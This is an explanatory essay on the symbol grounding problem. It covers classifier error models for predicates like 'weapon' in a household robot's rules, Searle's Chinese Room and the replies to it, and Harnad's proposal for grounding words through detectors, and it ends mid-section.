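# The symbol grounding problem for predicates, and whether classifiers can ground terms like weapon or injury

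## Predicates, classifiers and error models

The symbol grounding problem in philosophy and artificial intelligence is how symbols, such as the words in a computer program, come to be about things in the world. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Stevan Harnad asked how a system's symbols could have a meaning of their own, and not only the meaning that human readers give them. The problem matters in practice because people write rules for machines in words such as "weapon", "injury" and "child", and engineers often connect those words to the world with classifiers. A classifier is a procedure, usually learned from examples, that takes an input such as a camera image and returns a label. If the label is wrong, a machine can apply the rule correctly to that label and still do what the rule forbids.

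### A rule and its symbols

Take the rule "do not hand a weapon to a child", for a household robot. In logical form it becomes:

for every x and every y: if weapon(x) and child(y), then not hand(x, y)

"Weapon", "child" and "hand" are predicates, terms that are true or false of things (or, for "hand", of pairs of things). The extension of a predicate is the set of things it is true of, so the extension of "weapon" is the set of all weapons. The formula weapon(x) is neither true nor false until we replace x with a name for a particular object, such as knife_3, the robot's internal name for the object on the table.

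From this formula, together with weapon(knife_3) and child(ana), a program can derive that the robot must not hand knife_3 to Ana, and it can reject any plan that contains that step. If Ana asks for knife_3, the program can also detect that the rule conflicts with another, such as "give a child whatever she asks for". Temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "until", extends these checks to sequences of actions. But the program works only on symbols in the strict sense, which are tokens with arbitrary shapes, handled by rules that depend only on those shapes. If "weapon" were replaced everywhere with "teaspoon" or "P17", every derivation would still go through. The derivations therefore cannot determine whether weapon(knife_3) is true of the object on the table.

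Grounding connects a symbol to the things it is about by some means other than more symbols. A written definition does not help much by itself. "A weapon is an object that someone made to injure people" replaces one predicate with several others that also need grounding. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) applies the same point to logic as a whole: a formula is a string of symbols, just as a sentence is, so translating the sentence into the formula does not connect it to the things it is about.

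Planning researchers use "grounded" in a much weaker sense. *ViPlan* (2025), a benchmark for planning from images, follows the custom of calling weapon(knife_3) a "grounded" predicate, which means only that the name "knife_3" has replaced the variable x, one symbol for another. *ViPlan* also notes that classical planning takes a correct list of facts as given.

In a robot, software usually decides whether a predicate is true by taking in sensor data and returning true or false. *From Pixels to Predicates* (2025) makes this software, the classifier, part of the predicate, along with a name and a list of arguments. Quartey's doctoral thesis on robots, *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026), keeps the parts separate. The name and arguments define the condition, and an "evaluator" connects it to geometry or sensor data. Read literally, the first definition implies that anything the classifier for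 "weapon" accepts is a weapon, so the classifier can never be wrong. Anyone who wants to count its mistakes needs a separate standard for which objects are weapons.

Quartey also describes a problem with how planners store facts. Planners usually keep a list of what is true and treat everything absent from it as false. This makes searching for a plan easier, but a robot's failure to detect a book does not show that there is no book. With the weapon rule, this convention makes a missed detection dangerous. If the camera software misses the knife, weapon(knife_3) never reaches the list, the planner treats it as false, and the rule no longer stops the robot from handing the knife over.

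### Counting a classifier's errors

Many classifiers return a score, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which an object counts as a weapon. A lower cut-off catches more weapons but also flags more harmless objects, such as umbrellas. A tester has to compare the results against labels to find out how many of each it flags.

Those labels are the reference standard, which the tester treats as correct when counting errors. Much of the vocabulary comes from medicine, where people have long had to work with imperfect tests. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma et al., 2015), a checklist for reports on the accuracy of medical tests, defines a reference standard as the best available method for establishing whether a condition is present, and reserves "gold standard" for a method that makes no errors. For weapons, the reference standard might be the majority verdict of three security officers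 who pick up and examine each object. Even when the officers are wrong, the tester counts any disagreement with their verdict as the classifier's error.

Suppose a tester shows a weapon detector 1,000 objects that the officers call weapons and 1,000 that they do not. (The numbers are invented.) A confusion matrix sets out the result, giving for each true class the share of cases that received each label:

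| | Weapon, by the reference standard | Not a weapon, by the reference standard |
|---|---|---|
| Detector flags it | 900 (90%) | 50 (5%) |
| Detector does not flag it | 100 (10%) | 950 (95%) |

Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of true cases that the classifier labels as cases, here 90%. The false positive rate is the share of non-cases that it labels as cases, here 5%. Medical authors more often report specificity, which is one minus the false positive rate.

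A guard can't tell from these two figures alone how far to trust an alarm. The guard also needs the base rate, the share of all inputs that are true cases in the place where people will use the classifier. In the top row of the table, 900 of the 950 flagged objects are weapons, or about 95%, but the guard can't rely on that percentage because the tester chose to make half the objects in the test weapons. *Calculating Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values for Correlated Eye Data* warns against reading such a percentage directly from the table in medical studies that recruit equal numbers of patients and healthy people.

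The correct figure follows from counting. Let s be the sensitivity, f the false positive rate and b the base rate, and let N objects pass the detector. Of these, bN are weapons, and the detector flags s·b·N of them. The other (1 − b)N objects are harmless, and it flags f·(1 − b)·N of those. Divide the correct alarms by all alarms, and N cancels:

P = s·b / (s·b + f·(1 − b))

P is the share of alarms that are correct, which medical authors call the positive predictive value. If the same detector is used where one object in 1,000 is a weapon, then among 100,000 objects it flags 90 of the 100 weapons and 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless objects. Of these 5,085 alarms, 90 are correct, so P is about 1.8%, compared with the 95% a reader might expect from the test table.

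Even if the detector caught every weapon, P would rise only to about 2%, because harmless objects produce nearly all the alarms. To make half the alarms correct at this base rate, the engineers would have to cut the false positive rate from 5% to roughly 0.09%. *Testing as Prevention of Resistance in Bacteria Causing Sexually Transmitted Infections*, a modelling study for Germany, rearranges the formula for P to give the lowest base rate at which a test reaches a chosen P. For the invented detector to reach a P of one half, about 5% of objects, or one in every 19, would have to be weapons.

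How much a low P matters depends on what happens after an alarm. If the household robot wrongly flags a wooden spoon, it only refuses to pass it on, so the errors to worry about are missed knives. With the same numbers, about one in 9,500 unflagged objects is a weapon, compared with one in 1,000 of all objects. A failure to detect a weapon is therefore some evidence that there isn't one, but judging how strong that evidence is requires knowing the error rates.

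An error model is a stated account of how often a classifier's labels are wrong, and under what conditions. The simplest one consists of s and f plus a description of the test. The description is easy to forget. *Is "no test is better than a bad test"?*, a paper on mass testing for COVID-19, treats sensitivity and specificity as depending on the test alone. Bossuyt and colleagues regard it as well established that both also vary with the setting, with how patients present and with which tests they have already had. Their view is surely the safer one for weapon detectors. A detector that finds 90% of knives on a bare table may find far fewer under a tea towel. Such a difference between the conditions of testing and the conditions of use is called distribution shift, and putting the right base rate into the formula does not correct for it. *TRIAGE*, which deals with AI models in medicine, likewise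 cautions that confusion-matrix figures are limited to the data used to calculate them.

Bossuyt and colleagues add that the estimates can differ because researchers define the reference standard differently. For the invented detector, suppose that 300 of the 1,000 weapons were kitchen knives and that the detector flagged 270 of them. If the officers now decide that kitchen knives are not weapons, the sensitivity stays at 90% (630 of 700), but the false positive rate rises from 5% to about 25% (320 of 1,300), even though the detector and the images have not changed.

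### Meaning for the system and reliability for its users

Throughout these counts, "weapon" has had the meaning people give it, which the officers knew before they labelled anything. Harnad asked whether a system's symbols mean anything to the system itself. That is a separate question from whether people who already know what "weapon" means can rely on the system's labels, though the word "grounding" makes the two easy to confuse.

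*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), a philosophical paper, describes intrinsic meaning as the meaning that representations have in themselves, regardless of how outside interpreters read them. Derived meaning is given by people, as with the marks in a book. Intrinsic meaning is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliable labels. A smoke alarm's beep has only derived meaning, since it means "fire" to the people in the house and nothing to the alarm, but they are right to leave the building when they hear it. A new recruit in airport security understands "weapon" as well as anyone and can still overlook a pistol in the X-ray image of a full suitcase.

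In *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2015), the philosopher Vincent Müller drew a related distinction between a hard problem, how physics gives rise to meaning at all, and an easy one, how to explain the behaviour and function that go with meaning and reproduce them in artificial agents. He argued that the hard problem involves the conscious experience of understanding and may be badly posed, and he thought only the easy one urgent. Making a classifier reliable is a more modest goal than solving even the easy problem, as one of Müller's objections shows. The AI researcher Luc Steels had offered robots that learn to communicate as a solution to the grounding problem. Müller asked to whom the robots' "success" was a success, since people outside the system had defined it. This is a fair objection to a claim about meaning, but it doesn't apply to a weapon detector, because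 its users want success by their own definition.

A system that understood what weapons are for might recognise an unfamiliar one, such as a sharpened toothbrush, while a system that had learned only what guns and knives look like would miss it. A tester can check this by collecting unfamiliar weapons and counting the misses, without first deciding what the system understands.

### Three jobs for people

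A classifier with a good error model still leaves people with three separate jobs. They have to fix the definition, including whether "weapon" covers kitchen knives, replicas or hammers. They have to apply that definition to a large number of examples to produce the reference labels. They also have to decide individual cases, such as when the detector has flagged an object that a twelve-year-old wants to use to peel potatoes.

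All three jobs appear in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025). The Google DeepMind team tested whether AI models can tell which instructions a robot should not carry out, using plain-English rules such as "Robots should not handle sharp objects near humans". They decline to recommend one set of rules for everybody because rules have to fit different legal, cultural and administrative settings, so they leave the definitions to others. A language model drafted some of the reference labels, and people then checked and sometimes corrected them. This checking was limited. The test set has 1,140 human labels for 2,273 instructions, while the training set has about 2.9 million instructions and no human labels.

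Bossuyt and colleagues' checklist includes an item for reporting whether the people who applied the reference standard had already seen the test result. This matters for labels of this kind because a labeller who has seen a machine's answer may be inclined to agree with it, which would make the machine's error rate look lower than it is.

People most want to delegate the judgment of individual cases, and Sermanet and colleagues' chainsaw example shows what that judgment involves. An instruction to grasp the chainsaw and cut the leg off a table may be fine for a construction robot demolishing a wooden structure, but not for a robot butler clearing the dinner table. Both scenes contain a chainsaw, so a perfect classifier for chainsaws, or for weapons, would not distinguish them. The designers could write the setting into the rule, but they would then be back to fixing definitions, and the definition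 would be longer. In the experiments, an AI model judged the cases, and with the best set of rules its answers matched the reference labels 84.3% of the time.

If the robot hands Ana a knife she should not have, the definition may have left out kitchen knives, or the labellers may have marked them as harmless. The detector may have raised the alarm, but a parent who had already dismissed fifty false alarms that week may have dismissed it too. Or the detector may have missed the knife under the tea towel, which is the only one of these failures that better training images would help prevent.

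## The Chinese Room

Harnad's question about what symbols mean to the system that uses them grew out of a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) set out to refute what he called "strong AI", the view that a computer running the right program literally understands things and that the program explains how people understand them. He had no objection to "weak AI", the use of computers as tools for studying the mind.

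### The man and the rulebook

Searle's example was a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. A human reader who is asked whether the man ate the hamburger says no, although the story doesn't say so. Schank's program could give the same kind of answer because it stored a "script", a description of what usually happens in restaurants.

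To find out whether such a program understands the story, Searle imagined doing its job himself. He is locked in a room and knows no Chinese. He receives three batches of Chinese writing and rules in English for matching the symbols in one batch with those in another by their shapes alone. The rules also tell him which symbols to hand back. The people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the symbols he returns "answers" and the rules a "program", but he knows none of this. Eventually the rules and his skill at following them become so good that nobody can distinguish his answers from a native speaker's.

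The people outside also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers as any English speaker would. To someone reading the answers, the Chinese ones are as good as the English ones. But he knows that the English story is about a hamburger, while for the Chinese story he only knows which shapes follow which. He is in the same position as the household robot's planning program, which would work just as well if "weapon" were renamed "P17".

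The idea of a person acting as a computer predates Searle's paper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* traces it to Alan Turing, who in 1948 described a "paper machine", a set of written instructions for playing chess that a person could follow without knowing the game. In a 1961 Soviet short story, 1,400 students in a stadium pass binary numbers to one another for four hours and learn the next day that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese.

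### Premises and replies

The argument can be set out in four premises and a conclusion:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program that gives an understanding of Chinese to anything that runs it.
2. The man in the room can run that program, whatever it is.
3. He does not come to understand Chinese by running it.
4. If he does not understand Chinese, then running the program has not produced understanding in anything else either.

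Conclusion: no program is enough, by itself, for understanding Chinese, and strong AI is false.

Searle later argued more generally that programs are not enough for minds, because programs are purely formal, minds have contents, and syntax (rules about shapes) is not enough for semantics (meaning). He uses the Chinese Room to support the claim about syntax.

Critics disagree about where the argument goes wrong, and some of them accept it as far as it goes:

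| Reply | What its defenders hold | What they reject |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | The man, rulebook and notes together understand Chinese | Premise 4 |
| Virtual mind | The running program creates a new mind, which is neither the man nor the whole system | Premise 4 |
| Robot | A computer with a camera and limbs could understand | The extension from the room to robots |
| Brain simulator | A program that copied a Chinese speaker's neurons would understand | The extension from Schank's program to every program |
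| Intuition | The man may be wrong about what he understands | Premise 3 |
| Other minds | We judge other people by their behaviour, so we should judge the room by its behaviour too | Premise 3 or 4 |
| Many mansions | Future machines may have whatever it is that brains have | Nothing |

Searle accepted the last of these, though he thought it changed the subject. He believed that human beings are machines that think, and that an artificial machine with the same causal powers as a brain would think too. He denied only that a machine could think just by running a program.

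### The systems reply

Defenders of the systems reply agree that the man understands no Chinese, but they argue that the whole system does. They compare him to the processor in a computer, which is only one part of the machine.

Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and all the stored symbols, do every calculation in his head, and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not know which squiggle means "hamburger".

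Some defenders respond that a subsystem inside the man understands Chinese, even though he does not. Searle replied that the subsystem that handles English knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the supposed Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". The only reason to credit the Chinese subsystem with understanding is that its answers are right, and the dispute is about whether right answers are enough.

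But Searle's answer has a gap, because a part of a person can do things that the person cannot. The philosopher Jack Copeland's example is that modules in our brains solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball, which most of us could not solve if asked. David Cole, another philosopher, imagined people outside the room asking in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers would not describe Searle's height or breakfast, or draw on his memories. If anyone understood the questions, it would be somebody else, so we cannot tell from Searle's ignorance of Chinese whether that somebody exists.

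Harnad (2001), in *Minds, Machines and Searle 2*, dismissed this kind of speculation, which he thought could rescue even creationism. He conceded that it shows Searle's argument is not a proof, but he considered Searle's conclusion the only plausible prediction from what we know. Cole's example doesn't really change that. It shows whose mind a second one would be, but the only evidence that a second mind exists is still the room's answers.

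### The robot reply

Defenders of the robot reply grant that a computer shut in a room cannot know what a hamburger is. Most people know because they have seen, made or eaten one. The defenders therefore suggest putting the computer in a robot with a television camera, arms and legs, and letting it walk about, hammer nails and handle food. Its symbols would then get their meaning from its interactions with the things they refer to. A weapon detector connected to a planning program is a small version of this robot.

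Searle first pointed out that the robot reply already gives up strong AI, because it adds causal connections to the outside world that are not part of the program. He then argued that these additions do not help anyway. If the man is inside the robot, some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the robot's arms, but he knows neither fact. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the camera's output reaches him as binary digits on a ticker tape in the corner of the room. He has more symbols to process but cannot learn from them what any of the symbols mean.

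Suppose the man replaces the household robot's planner. The detector recognises the knife on the table and sends him a slip with a squiggle that stands for weapon(knife_3). He looks up the squiggle in the rulebook and finds a rule against sending out a certain other squiggle. He follows it, so the robot's arm stays still and Ana does not get the knife. The rule has worked, even though the man does not know that the knife or Ana exists.

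The philosopher Jerry Fodor, replying to Searle in 1980, agreed that a program alone is not enough but thought Searle's conclusion about robots did not follow. A man passing slips of paper may provide the wrong kind of connection between symbols and the world, but another kind might be right. Fodor admitted that nobody knew what the right kind was.

Around this time many philosophers were coming to think that words and thoughts get their meaning from causal connections with things. Roughly, on this view, a system has the concept of a kiwi if it has an internal state connected in the right way to the presence of kiwis. Nothing in the system has to know that the state is about kiwis, so it would not matter if a man inside didn't know. Searle rejected this view and continued to tie meaning to consciousness, so his argument against the robot is much more convincing to people who already share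 his view of meaning.

### What Harnad kept and what he changed

Harnad edited *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, which published Searle's paper with 27 commentaries. Harnad recalled that the paper did not impress him at first and that, as editor, he could not join the debate in the journal. When he later wrote a critique for another journal, he considered himself Searle's opponent. Searle wrote back that Harnad agreed with him on the essential point, and asked why he didn't just say so.

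Their shared point was that understanding cannot consist only of symbol manipulation. Harnad restated the argument as an attack on computationalism, the theory that mental states are computational states. Computationalists also hold that the hardware running a program makes no difference. So if running a certain program amounts to understanding Chinese, then everything that runs it understands Chinese, including Searle. He doesn't, so the theory is false. A computationalist could object that Searle is too slow or is the wrong kind of hardware, but would then be admitting that the hardware matters.

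Harnad disagreed with Searle about robots. In *Minds, Machines and Searle* (1989), he based his case on transducers, devices such as camera sensors that turn light or some other physical input into a signal. His simplest example was a thermostat. A program can simulate one by comparing two numbers and printing a 1 for "turn on the furnace". In a real thermostat, a computer could make the decision, but it could not replace the thermometer or the furnace. Similarly, a program can simulate a camera, but a robot cannot see unless something responds to the light.

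Searle's argument requires him to do everything the machine does and still lack the mental state in question. Harnad argued that Searle cannot meet this requirement with a robot. If he takes over only the symbol manipulation between the camera and the motors, he is not doing everything the robot does, so it is no surprise that he fails to see what the robot is supposed to see. If he also does the camera's job by looking at the scene himself, he does see it.

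This also revives the systems reply. Searle's answer to that reply depends on a person being able, in principle, to memorise the rulebook and so absorb the whole system. If the system includes a camera, the man cannot absorb all of it, so his failure to understand Chinese no longer shows that the whole system fails to understand it.

Harnad's argument has limits, though. It concerns perceiving objects, and perceiving a knife is not the same as understanding the word "weapon". A man who watches the robot's screen sees the knife, but he still has to work out which squiggle goes with it. (The philosopher Tim Crane thought that he would soon manage this if he began acting among Chinese speakers.) Even if Searle's argument does not apply to a robot, it does not follow that the robot understands anything. Searle was not persuaded, and wrote in *The Failures of Computationalism* (Searle, 1993) that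 he and Harnad agreed about the "knockout blow" to strong AI and about little else.

### The Total Turing Test

Harnad proposed a stricter version of Turing's test for deciding which machines to credit with a mind. In the original, a computer passes if people who exchange written messages with it cannot tell it from a person. To pass his Total Turing Test, a robot must also be indistinguishable from a person in what it does with objects, including how it sees, handles, names and describes them.

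Harnad later arranged such tests in a series and illustrated it with an artificial duck. The written test, T2, is like requiring the duck only to quack. The robot test, T3, also requires it to walk and swim like a duck. T4 adds the requirement that its insides match a real duck's. Even T2 sets a high standard, since the machine has to be able to correspond with anyone for a lifetime. Harnad ranked "toy" tests, which cover only a fragment of what people can do, below all of these.

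In 1989 Harnad held that only a mechanism that passes the Total Turing Test can understand. One of his reasons was that engineers can imitate a small part of human ability with any number of specialised tricks, but fewer designs will work as a machine takes on more of what people do. A weapon detector imitates only a small part of that ability, so it passes a toy test at best. According to the abstract of Harnad's *Grounding Symbols in the Analog World with Neural Nets* (1993), the Chinese Room argument would not apply to a symbol system that receives its sensory categories through transducers and neural networks. A household robot with a weapon detector could fit that description, but it would fall far short of the Total Turing Test, so by Harnad's standard it would not understand "weapon".

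Harnad wrote in *Other Bodies, Other Minds* that no Turing Test can guarantee that a body has a mind. The philosopher Larry Hauser pointed out in *Reaping the Whirlwind* (1993) that Harnad also regarded private experience as the only evidence of consciousness. If it is the only evidence, then no test of behaviour makes it even probable that a machine thinks, and it is hard to see what adding arms and a camera to Turing's test achieves.

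### Why better performance does not help

Searle assumes that the program's answers are perfect. Raising a program's accuracy from 60% to 99% therefore only brings it closer to the case he describes, and no score can refute him. A low score does not support him either, because he does not argue that programs will fail. In 2001, Robert Damper dismissed the Chinese Room as useless because a program that could converse so well was still science fiction. That objection looks dated now that language models exist, but they do not refute Searle's argument.

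Searle took the same position on robots. Asked to imagine one with a simulated human brain and entirely human behaviour, he agreed that it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to credit it with a mind, as long as we knew nothing more about it. He thought we would abandon that conclusion once we learned that a formal program produced the behaviour.

The other-minds reply challenges this move. We have only behaviour to go on with other people too, so why treat a computer differently? Searle answered that the issue is what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know they do. Hauser, who also wrote the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, found this unconvincing, because asking whether a computer thinks is asking about another mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another problem with Searle's position. If a machine could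 use language as well as people do in every context and still not "really" understand it, no test could detect real understanding.

A better weapon detector would not help the man in the robot either. If it missed 1% of knives instead of 10%, the family would be safer, but he would know no more about knives.

### The critics and the state of the dispute

Daniel Dennett called the Chinese Room an "intuition pump", a story that leads people to a conclusion by making it feel obvious. He thought the story hides the importance of speed. A man looking up rules by hand would take far too long over each answer, and a creature that cannot keep up with its surroundings is not intelligent in any practical sense. Tim Maudlin replied that slowness does not rule out thought or consciousness. If we met aliens who thought a thousand times faster than we do, we would not conclude that we had never understood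 our own languages.

Dennett's more serious objection is that all meaning is derived and none is intrinsic. In his view, we attribute beliefs to animals, other people and even ourselves because doing so lets us predict behaviour, and there is no further fact that makes the attribution correct. If he is right, Searle is asking computers for something that people don't have either. Anyone who accepts this doesn't need the robot reply, and the question Harnad took from Searle largely disappears.

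Paul and Patricia Churchland (*Scientific American*, 1990) agreed that the room does not understand Chinese but thought it a poor guide to what other machines could do. They imagined someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light cannot consist of electromagnetic waves. The theory is true, but the magnet moves far too slowly to produce visible light. Similarly, they argued, we cannot trust our intuitions about a system as complex as a brain, which understands English although no single neuron does. The analogy is a good reason to distrust the feeling that the room *obviously* lacks understanding. It is less useful for showing that some other computer does understand, because physicists had independent evidence that light is electromagnetic and we have nothing comparable for understanding.

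The Churchlands preferred networks of many simple units working in parallel, as neurons do, over programs that follow rules one at a time. Searle responded by imagining a gymnasium full of English speakers, each following a few of the rules, and said that no individual there would understand Chinese and neither would the group as a whole. He had answered the brain simulator reply similarly, with a man who opens and closes valves in a system of water pipes arranged like a Chinese speaker's neurons. Both answers rely on readers sharing his intuition about the whole system, and the Churchlands had told readers not to trust that intuition.

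David Chalmers parodied the more general argument by reasoning that recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. The mistake is to treat a running program as if it were only the program's text. Searle compared running such a program to simulating a rainstorm on a computer, which gets nobody wet. Whether his comparison fits depends on whether understanding is more like a physical thing, such as a cake or a rainstorm, or more like a calculation, which a computer performs rather than merely simulates.

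Harnad estimated in 2001 that the overwhelming majority of those who had discussed the Chinese Room argument thought it wrong, including many who agreed that computers cannot understand. Hauser, who sides with the critics, calls the debate "inconclusive" in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He adds that even a successful argument would show only that thinking is not the same thing as computing. Computers might still think if they also had whatever else thinking requires.

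The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also leaves the debate unresolved, but it suggests a way around the problem. A running computer is a physical machine whose states cause one another, and people describe those states as symbols for convenience. Any meaning the states have must therefore come from their causes and effects. In one group of theories, a state's meaning depends on its connections to other states inside the system, so a state means "kiwi" because of its links to "bird" and "flightless". In another, it depends on the state's connection to actual kiwis. The second approach requires a state for "weapon" to be connected to weapons in the right way, which is hard to specify when a detector also responds to umbrellas.

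## Harnad's zebra and the detectors behind a word

Anyone who thinks "weapon" gets its meaning from a connection with weapons has to say what that connection is. In his 1990 paper, Harnad proposed that learned detectors connect a small number of words to things, and that definitions built from those words connect the rest. In his example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from the phrase "striped horse", and can then identify a zebra the first time they see one.

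### A dictionary with no way out

Harnad defined a "symbol system" in eight parts. It has physical tokens with arbitrary shapes, and explicit rules for manipulating them based only on those shapes. The rules are themselves strings of tokens, and they work by combining tokens. Some tokens are simple and others are composite. People can interpret the whole system consistently, so that its strings stand for objects or facts. The household robot's planner meets the whole definition. A thermostat behaves as if it followed the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees", but it is not a symbol system because it contains no tokens that spell out the rule.

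The symbol grounding problem arises because people supply the interpretation of the symbols. Harnad asked his readers to imagine learning Chinese using only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Each string of characters leads only to other strings, so the learner never finds out what any of them means. Harnad thought this would be difficult but possible for an adult who already has a language. Codebreakers have done something similar with ancient scripts, but they relied on their own language and their knowledge of the world. He thought it would be impossible for someone learning a first language, and added in a note that access to everything ever written in Chinese would not help.

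That note now reads like a comment on language models, which learn largely from text. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly concludes that these models get around the grounding problem without solving it, because people gave the training texts their meaning by perceiving things, handling them and holding one another to account for what they said. Many current models also learn from images, which makes the comparison with a dictionary less exact for those models.

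### Telling horses apart and naming them

Harnad's solution to the problem of words defined only by other words starts with two abilities that people have before they can describe anything. The first is discrimination, the ability to judge whether two things are the same and how much they differ. The second is identification, the ability to give the same name to everything in a category. A visitor to a stable can see that two animals differ without knowing that either is a horse.

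Harnad proposed that discrimination relies on "iconic representations", internal copies that preserve the shape of what reaches the senses, such as the outline a horse casts on the retina. The brain can compare two horses without naming them, by laying one copy over the other and registering the mismatch.

Icons are no use for naming, though, because there are too many of them and they blend into one another. A horse's outline, for example, shades gradually into a mule's or a donkey's. Identifying a horse requires a filter that discards most of the icon and keeps only the features that reliably distinguish horses from things we might confuse with them. Harnad called the filter's output a "categorical representation", which engineers would now call the output of a classifier. He suggested that a neural network could learn the filter from examples and corrections.

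The features the filter keeps depend on the alternatives the learner has to tell apart. Harnad (1987), in *Re: The symbol grounding problem*, a post to an internet newsgroup, wrote that the question "What's that?" always invites the reply "Compared to what?" A learner who has met only horses and giraffes can tell them apart by neck length, but needs another feature to tell a horse from a donkey.

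A well-known objection is that many categories have no features common to all their members. Wittgenstein's example was "game", which covers chess, football and patience. Harnad answered that nobody had yet looked properly, and that categories we recognise by sight must have such features or we could not sort them as well as we do. More abstract categories might get their connection to the world through definitions. Neural networks have since learned to recognise horses from photographs, which partly supports his view. But features that distinguish horses from everything else in a collection of photographs may fail to do so outside it.

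### From names to statements

Harnad denied that a detector gives a word its meaning. He called a set of detectors with names attached "just an inert taxonomy". A device that produces "horse" whenever a horse appears has not stated that this is a horse, because nothing in it functions as "this" or "is". The names become symbols only when the system can combine them into propositions that people can interpret systematically.

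"Zebra" is his example of such a combination:

"zebra" = "horse" & "stripes"

The system represents a zebra only by a string combining the symbols "horse" and "stripes". Since detectors already connect those symbols to the world, "zebra" inherits their connections. The Chinese word works the same way, combining the characters for "striped" and "horse".

By this standard, the label on an alarm that does nothing but light up when it detects a knife has no meaning, and the propositions in a planner with no camera are ungrounded. Connecting the two systems gets closer to what Harnad wanted, but he did not think engineers could build a complete symbol system and add a camera afterwards. He argued that this plan treats picking out the right objects as a minor detail when it is most of the problem. His own design has no separate symbolic level, and what the system does with a symbol depends partly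 on the sensory features that ground it.

*Symbol Grounding and the Symbolic Theft Hypothesis* (Cangelosi, Greco and Harnad, 2002) describes a simulation of the idea in a small neural network, with 49 input units as a crude retina and six more for words. The network first learned to sort and name circles, ellipses, squares and rectangles. Then, with the retina switched off, it learned to pair "square" with "symmetric" and "rectangle" with "asymmetric". When the researchers showed it the shapes again, it produced both the shape's name and the new word in 80% of cases. In a second version, it learned "horse", "stripes", "turtle" and "spots" from pictures and "zebra" from words alone, and it correctly named pictures of zebras it had never seen.

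The researchers call these toy models, and a fifth of the cases failed even in a world of four shapes. The network had learned only that certain names go together, which is far less than forming and combining statements. Cangelosi later judged, in *Solutions and Open Challenges for the Symbol Grounding Problem*, that the step from linking words with objects to linking words with one another needed the most research.

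Cangelosi and colleagues also asked what a creature gains by learning from words. They simulated foragers that eat mushrooms with one feature, mark the location of those with another, and return to those that have both. Some foragers learned when to return by trial and error, which the researchers called "toil", and others learned it from the calls of other foragers, which they called "theft". The thieves returned correctly to 55 mushrooms and the toilers to 44, and when the two groups competed, thieves made up the whole population within ten generations. The case for theft is even stronger with weapons, because a robot learning by trial and error what a pistol does could hurt someone.

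### What Harnad did not ask of engineers

In a note, Harnad wrote that symbol grounding is strictly a problem for cognitive modelling, not for AI in general. If ungrounded symbols are enough for a useful machine, such as an automated dictionary, they need not mean anything to the machine. He expected grounding to improve performance in robotics and machine vision, which is a reason to try it but not a requirement for every machine. The maker of a weapon detector can therefore accept his whole argument and still build the detector.

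In his 1990 paper, Harnad proposed checking whether a system is a symbol system in the strict sense and whether it can discriminate, identify and describe everything its symbols refer to. A system that passed both checks would have meanings that did not depend on an outside interpreter, though Harnad allowed that it might still lack subjective meaning. In *Symbol Grounding is an Empirical Problem*, Harnad (1993) wrote more bluntly, "Grounding does not equal meaning".

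In another note, about mistakes, Harnad borrowed an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke. People give the name "gold" to a shiny yellow metal and later discover fool's gold, which is also shiny and yellow. The features they had relied on don't distinguish the two, so they look for better ones. Harnad added that they could arrive at real gold even if every sample up to then had been fool's gold. "Gold" would still be the right word for what they had been trying to pick out, and the old features would have been a close enough approximation to start from.

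So a detector's features are provisional, and it can be wrong about the word it grounds. If the classifier were instead built into the predicate, whatever it accepted would be a weapon by definition. But the gold example depends on people who try to pick something out and notice when they have failed. A weapon detector that accepts a toy pistol has no such aim of its own. Philosophers have different theories about what could make its output a mistake, and in practice its users decide whether it is one.

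### When both detectors can be wrong

Harnad described detectors that "reliably" pick out horses and stripes, and he did not work out what happens when they are less than perfect. Suppose that the horse detector fires for 95% of zebras and the stripes detector for 90%. (These numbers are invented too.) Of 1,000 zebras, the horse detector catches 950. If the stripes detector is just as likely to succeed on those 950 as on the others, it catches 90% of them, which is 855. The sensitivity of the combined zebra detector is then:

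0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855

The multiplication is valid only if the two detectors' errors are independent given the truth, meaning that a zebra missed by one detector is no more or less likely to be missed by the other. If the errors are not independent, the answer changes, but not by much. At worst, the horse detector's 50 misses and the stripes detector's 100 misses are all different animals, and the combined sensitivity is 85%. At best, the stripes detector also misses every zebra that the horse detector misses, and the combined sensitivity is 90%.

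The average can still hide poor detection in some conditions. Suppose 800 of the zebras appear in daylight, where each detector catches 99%, and 200 at dusk, where the horse detector catches 79% and the stripes detector 54%. The overall rates are still 95% and 90%. If the errors are independent within each kind of light, the combined detector catches about 869 zebras, slightly more than before, but it misses about 115 of the 200 at dusk.

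False alarms are more sensitive to the details. Suppose that each detector also fires for 5% of the things that lack its feature. With independent errors, the chance of a "zebra" label depends on the object:

| Object | Horse detector fires | Stripes detector fires | Both fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 95% | 90% | 85.5% |
| Brown horse | 95% | 5% | 4.75% |
| Striped tent | 5% | 90% | 4.5% |
| Grey rock | 5% | 5% | 0.25% |

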